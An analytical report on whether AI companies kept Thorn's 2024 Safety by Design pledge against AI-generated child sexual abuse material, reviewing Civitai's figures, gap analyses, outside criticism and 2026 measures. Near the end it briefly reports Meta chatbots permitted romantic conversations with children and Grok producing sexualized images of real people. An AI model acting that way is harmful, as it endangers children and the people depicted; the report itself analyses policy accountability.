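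Mistral AI was waiting for the details of the EU's AI Act before adding a section. Civitai had not added one in any of the four reports. It worried that the information could direct offenders to models without safeguards. That is a reasonable concern about publishing the information, but Civitai could still collect it privately and use it to decide which models to host, as Portnoff pointed out.

Thorn also listed three gaps for Mistral AI that concern newer products:

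- It had no policies or processes against the use of AI agents, which carry out a series of actions with little supervision, to sexually exploit children.
- It had none against the use of its code-writing models to build nudifying services or models that make AIG-CSAM.
- It had no safeguards to stop customers from fine-tuning its models, meaning training them further on their own data, to produce abusive content.

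Mistral was the only developer of general-purpose models that let Thorn publish a gap analysis, so these gaps do not show that it was behind its larger competitors. Portnoff and Simpson also wrote that they had not yet seen meaningful safeguards for agents and code generation from anyone.

Civitai lets users fine-tune image models on its site by training small add-ons. It said that it screened every dataset users uploaded. It found 74 instances of CSAM in them and reported all of them. Invoke also accepted training data from customers but did not screen it.

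### Civitai's record and how to read its numbers

Change over time is easiest to trace at Civitai because it appears in all four reports and publishes the most figures. On its first scorecard, in July 2024, Portnoff found no gap on the research commitment, one of nine. Civitai had made some progress on four others and had not started on two, provenance and documentation. The remaining two, on training data and stress testing, did not apply because Civitai does not develop its own models.

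By January 2025 the commitment on products also had no gaps, mainly because Civitai had begun screening the output of its hosted models. In the report covering the period to April 2025, Thorn still listed gaps on the other five commitments that applied. One gap, present from the start, was that Civitai did not check its site against shared lists of known CSAM. It was still trying to license the matching software from Microsoft, a fellow signatory.

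The table shows Civitai's own figures. In July 2024 the company could provide only one figure, its 72 reports to NCMEC in the first half of the year.

| Total since April 2024 | October 2024 | January 2025 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged prompts | Over 120,000 | 252,511 | 338,292 |
| AIG-CSAM found in output | Over 100 | 178 | 191 |
| Models built for AIG-CSAM and removed | 5 to 10 a month | 183 | 258 |
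| Blocked uploads of such models | Over 400 | Not given | 380 |

The count of flagged prompts is a running total, which can only rise, so its growth is weak evidence of a trend. Subtracting each total from the next gives at most about 132,000 new prompts between October and January and about 86,000 in the following three months, a drop of about a third. This comparison is rough, because Civitai said in October that only 100,000 of the 120,000 prompts could have led to AIG-CSAM, while the April figure counts only prompts for CSEM.

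A change in the number could come from more abuse, more users or better detection. Invoke, for example, had flagged 73 prompts by October 2024, 2,822 by January 2025 and 3,302 by April. The jump came in the quarter when it replaced an outside monitoring tool with its own. I'd guess the new tool explains most of the increase, though offenders may have discovered Invoke that winter.

 The same goes for the models that Civitai removed, since it began its daily searches for copies between the October and January reports.

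More figures would help to separate these explanations. The total number of requests would show whether abuse is growing faster than ordinary use. Civitai gave Portnoff this comparison only once, when it said that the prompts flagged by January were 0.027% of all requests. To rule out changes in detection, Civitai could run the same detector on samples of old and new prompts. Reviewers could also check a random sample of requests that the detector had not flagged, to estimate how many it misses. The number of accounts involved would show whether many people were trying or a few were trying thousands of times.

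Civitai's stated accuracy of 75 to 80% for its image detectors is also hard to interpret. If 270 of a million images were abusive, a detector that judged 80% of both abusive and harmless images correctly would catch 216 abusive images and miss 54. It would also flag about 200,000 harmless ones. Reviewers could hardly cope with that many, so Civitai probably measured accuracy in some other way. Separate rates for missed abuse and false alarms would be much more useful.

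The reported number of blocked model uploads fell from over 400 in October 2024 to 380 in April 2025, although both figures are supposedly totals since Civitai joined. In January, Civitai gave no figure because it was updating its tracking. Most likely, the new system produced a corrected count or the October figure was a loose estimate. But the new system may have started from zero, in which case the true total would be around 780 or more. Thorn published the lower figure without explaining the difference.

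### What changed in 2025

The last of the four reports recorded little progress at Invoke and Metaphysic. Invoke had published guidance on reporting abuse and made it harder for banned users to return, but it still did not screen uploads or output. Metaphysic still did not assess whether its own models could produce AIG-CSAM before using them.

Civitai changed more, but for reasons that had little to do with the pledge. In May 2025 it lost its card processor and said it would pause card payments from 23 May, after which users could no longer use cards to buy the site's currency for generating images (404 Media, *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*). The same month it banned models that imitate real people, citing pressure from payment companies and new laws in the United States and Europe (404 Media, *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*). It had already made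 content showing real people harder to find and stopped paying creators for it (404 Media, *Civitai Is Banning AI Generated Incest and Diapers*).

Civitai's ban on models of real people covered adults as well as children, but it bears directly on the pledge because offenders have built models that imitate particular children. One host's ban could not stop users from moving the models elsewhere. Civitai gave uploaders a short time before it removed the models, and users organized to save copies. They then uploaded thousands of them to Hugging Face, which is not a signatory, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

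## Outside judgments of whether the companies followed through

Few people outside the initiative have judged these commitments by name, so the most prominent verdict is Thorn's own. In an October 2025 blog post accompanying Portnoff and Simpson's annual report, Thorn called the first year's results "real wins" and said they showed that Safety by Design works when companies carry it out "with intention and rigor".

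### Does the evidence support Thorn's claim?

The claim rests on the post's unverified totals for the whole group: hundreds of thousands of blocked attempts to make harmful content, hundreds of abusive models removed, millions of warnings shown, and hundreds of thousands of reports to NCMEC. Civitai's counts could account for most of the first three totals. The reports to NCMEC cover both AI-generated and other CSAM, so US law probably already required large platforms to make many of them.

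Even accurate totals would not show that the approach works, because the companies gave Thorn no estimates of the abuse they had missed. Thorn published almost no figures from before April 2024, so there is hardly any baseline for comparison. Some safeguards were older than the pledge, and Invoke already had nine of its twenty mitigations in place when it signed. For most large companies, readers have no gap analysis showing which promises are still unfulfilled.

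The safeguards catch real abuse, and removing a model built to make AIG-CSAM is worthwhile even if no one can measure the effect on the total amount of such material.

Portnoff presented Thorn and All Tech Is Human's work at a conference in September 2025 and listed obstacles to better measurement besides the legal limits on testing, including a lack of standard test datasets and scalable methods. Testers also depend on the prompts they think of, so a good result may only mean that they missed the prompts that would have exposed a problem.

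Thorn does not present its reports as audits. Its strategy for accountability also includes legislation and technical standards, and Thorn (2025) wants the standards to make safeguards "measurable and auditable". In the October post, Thorn called for independent evaluation because outsiders can find problems that a company's staff miss. This plan is reasonable, but it does not justify the claim about effectiveness, which Thorn made before anyone had done such an evaluation.

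### Criticism from outside

The harshest criticism came about a week after the announcement, when 404 Media's *Tech Companies Promise to Try to Do Something* (2024) called the initiative "a woefully inadequate response" to a crisis that the technology had created. 404 Media argued that the pledge let companies say they were acting while they kept pursuing new revenue regardless of the harm to people. No company had reported anything yet, so this criticism was of the promises, not of how the companies kept them. 404 Media also complained that the initiative amounted to a white paper and some pledges. The four progress reports partly answer that complaint, but they reveal little about the companies' motives.

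Few other outside judgments seem to address the pledge by name, and no regulator or independent research group appears to have checked each company against the nine commitments. The closest substitutes are assessments of AI companies' promises in general. For example, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which compares AI developers' safety practices, found that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI made reassuring public statements that did not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. It therefore called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". This is a good reason to check what Google and OpenAI say about child safety, but it is not evidence that they broke this pledge.

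### A study of the White House commitments

Researchers have systematically assessed a different pledge. In 2023, fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. For *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each company had met them by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76% and settled the rest in discussion with their coauthors.

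The average score was 52%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each got 83%, and Apple came last with 13%. Seven of the sixteen companies signed Thorn's pledge. Six of them scored at least two thirds, and the seventh, Stability AI, scored 37%.

The scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company that kept a commitment but published nothing about it got a zero. Some companies got full marks for watermarking because they had no image or audio models to watermark. Only one indicator concerned children. Meta earned that point by partnering with Thorn and NCMEC, although Wang and colleagues noted that encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They doubted that commitments as vague as "protecting children" mean much.

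Their main criticism was that nobody had set up a way to monitor the commitments or report progress to the public. They recommended that future commitments be precise, fit each company's role in the industry, and come with disclosures that outsiders can verify.

Thorn's initiative does better on the first two points. It recommends fairly specific mitigations and identifies the kinds of company they suit. The gap analyses can also reveal problems involving more than one company. For instance, Portnoff and Simpson found that Mistral AI had not confirmed what safeguards its image supplier, Black Forest Labs, had in place. Thorn has published four reports, while the White House had no reporting procedure.

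Thorn's reports are harder to verify than the study by Wang and colleagues, which scored every company on the same indicators and published a justification for each score, with references to public documents that readers can check. Much of what companies told Thorn is not supported by public documents, and the annual report has no common scale. Wang and colleagues' method could be applied to the nine child safety commitments without the companies' cooperation. It would measure only what companies disclose, but it would cover the large companies that have no published gap analysis.

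### Thorn's three roles

Thorn organized the pledge, reports on the companies that signed it, and sells tools that help them keep it. OpenAI is a customer and Mistral AI used to be one. Thorn also uses the pledge in its marketing. Thorn's *Protect your AI model from misuse* (2025), a guide for AI companies, says that Thorn brought the top AI companies together to develop the principles. It then gives a checklist of safeguards for each stage of a model's life and offers software, red teaming and strategic advice to help companies put them in place. In the first half of 2026, 86 companies used Thorn's detection products, according to Thorn's *2026 mid-year update* (2026).

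This could bias Thorn in either direction. It might be too lenient with companies, since harsh findings could drive away customers or signatories, and a failed pledge would reflect badly on Thorn as its organizer. Or it might be too quick to find gaps that its own products could fill. For example, Thorn recommends CSAM-specific detection over general adult-content filters, which is probably good advice, but Thorn also sells that kind of detection.

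The published gap analyses show no clear bias by Thorn. It criticized Invoke for not screening uploads and output, a service Thorn offers. But it accepted Mistral AI's in-house replacement for Safer without any performance figures, which was, if anything, generous to a former customer. Four companies are too few to settle whether Thorn was biased, and OpenAI has no published gap analysis.

Thorn's position also has advantages. It knows the subject well, and companies tell it things they have not published elsewhere. Civitai tightened its rules on nudifying tools after Thorn criticized them, and an outsider might have had less influence. To keep these advantages, Thorn could continue collecting the companies' answers while an organization that sells nothing to the companies assesses them. Printing next to each company's entry whether it pays Thorn, and for what, would also help.

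### More AI-made abuse images online

The IWF has found more AI-made abuse images since the companies signed. In 2025 it identified 8,029 AI-generated images and videos of realistic child sexual abuse, 14% more than the year before, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). In the first half of 2026 it found 6,310 images, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, according to Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). The half-year figure covers only still images, so it is not comparable with the 8,029.

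Children are also reporting more images of themselves that they believe someone faked or altered to look explicit. A service that helps them get such images removed had received 420 of these reports, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026).

These numbers do not measure how well the signatories behaved. The IWF counts what it finds across the internet, whichever model made it, and its count can rise because there is more material or because its analysts have become better at finding it. Many of the images may come from models that no signatory can now control. Portnoff and Simpson note that in November 2024 the base model most popular with offenders on the dark web was an open one released before the pledge. People who had already downloaded it would still have had their copies even if every signatory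 had kept all nine promises from the first day.

The rise might also have been steeper without the pledge. Investigators often can't tell which model made an image, so they can't determine how much the signatories contribute to the rise. The figures do show that the pledge and everything else companies and governments have tried have not stopped the growth.

### Meta's chatbots and xAI's Grok

Two scandals since the pledge raise the question of what it covers. In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta had signed the pledge, but these rules probably did not break any of the nine commitments, which mostly concern abuse material and the tools for making it. The commitments also cover grooming, but Thorn defines that as text that offenders write, and Meta's rules concerned text from its own chatbots.

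The initiative does aim more broadly to prevent "other sexual harms against children", and Meta's rules were hard to reconcile with that aim. In October 2025, Thorn listed "chatbots with adult personas that sexually engage with child users" among the abusive tools that are too easy to find online. A future version of the pledge could address such chatbots directly.

In early 2026, users had xAI's chatbot Grok produce sexualized images of real people, including some of children. The pledge is clearly meant to prevent such images of children, but xAI is not one of the eleven signatories, so the episode is not evidence that signatories broke their commitments. It does show a weakness of voluntary commitments, since a company can avoid them by not signing.

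### New measures in 2026

OpenAI has announced two sets of child safety measures since the last progress report. The first was a policy blueprint in April 2026. OpenAI says in *Introducing the Child Safety Blueprint* that it incorporates feedback from NCMEC, two state attorneys general and Thorn, among others. The blueprint is mostly recommendations to lawmakers and the industry. In the document itself, *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), OpenAI asks states to outlaw AI-generated CSAM explicitly and to protect companies that test their models in good faith. It also wants companies to send NCMEC fewer, more complete reports that state whether the material is AI-made, which Thorn had also requested. The blueprint gives no figures on how well OpenAI's own safeguards work.

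In the foreword to OpenAI's Child Safety Blueprint, attorneys general Jeff Jackson of North Carolina and Derek Brown of Utah welcomed the blueprint, but added that the strength of any voluntary framework depends on how specific its commitments are and how willing the industry is to answer for them. In the *Statement on OpenAI Child Safety Blueprint* (2026) from the child advocacy group Fairplay, its director, Josh Golin, called the proposals "half-measures" that ignored harms such as sexual roleplay between chatbots and minors. He also said that other big technology companies had broken promises to protect children, and urged OpenAI to stop obstructing state legislation. Both comments apply fairly well to the 2024 pledge, though neither was about it.

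The second set, in November 2026, was more concrete. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new classifier for detecting CSAM, guidance for developers and support for investigators. Vetted organizations can use the classifier for free, and it also indicates whether an image may be AI-generated. OpenAI estimated that it would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026).

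That would help reviewers, because each flagged image would be about twice as likely to contain abuse. It would not increase the share of abusive images detected, and the estimate does not measure how many both tools miss. Some of the evidence comes from other companies that tried the classifier. Reviewers at one of them, fal, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM.

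OpenAI also began interrupting ChatGPT users who look for abusive material. It shows them a warning, points them to help, removes the conversation and pauses their access for 24 hours, as Newsroom America reported. These steps fit the pledge's commitments on prevention and research, but OpenAI might have taken them anyway.

The principles have also had some influence on companies that did not sign. Runway, which makes AI video tools, says in *Our Approach to Child Safety* (McDowell, 2026) that its approach "closely aligns" with them. It describes its safeguards under the same three headings, Develop, Deploy and Maintain. It says it manually reviews all flagged content and sent NCMEC 516 reports in 2025. This is about as much as some signatories have disclosed, but Runway has not promised to publish progress updates, and Thorn has not compared Runway's statement with the principles.

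### Standards and law

Standards and laws could make up for some of the weaknesses of a voluntary pledge. In 2024, Thorn led the effort to set up an IEEE working group, which has since drafted a standard on Safety by Design. The draft is a "recommended practice", an IEEE document that advises companies without binding them. Once approved, it would still give auditors an agreed text to check companies against, and governments or business customers could require companies to follow it.

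The EU's AI Act places binding duties on developers of general-purpose models. Its Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they meet those duties. Thorn contributed to the code and says its input helped get CSAM treated as a "systemic risk", the category for large-scale dangers that developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce.

The law was already affecting companies' plans in 2025, but it did not always speed them up. Mistral AI told Portnoff and Simpson that its plans for red teaming, provenance and model cards were pending the final details of the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute observed in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Some of these frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds or truly independent audits, so legal pressure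 seems to have produced more documents without necessarily making them easier to verify.

In the IWF's *AI CSAM Report 2026*, its chief executive, Kerry Smith, called for safety by design to become "a non-negotiable standard" in AI development, with governments setting the requirements. Such requirements could also apply to companies that never made the pledge, including xAI.
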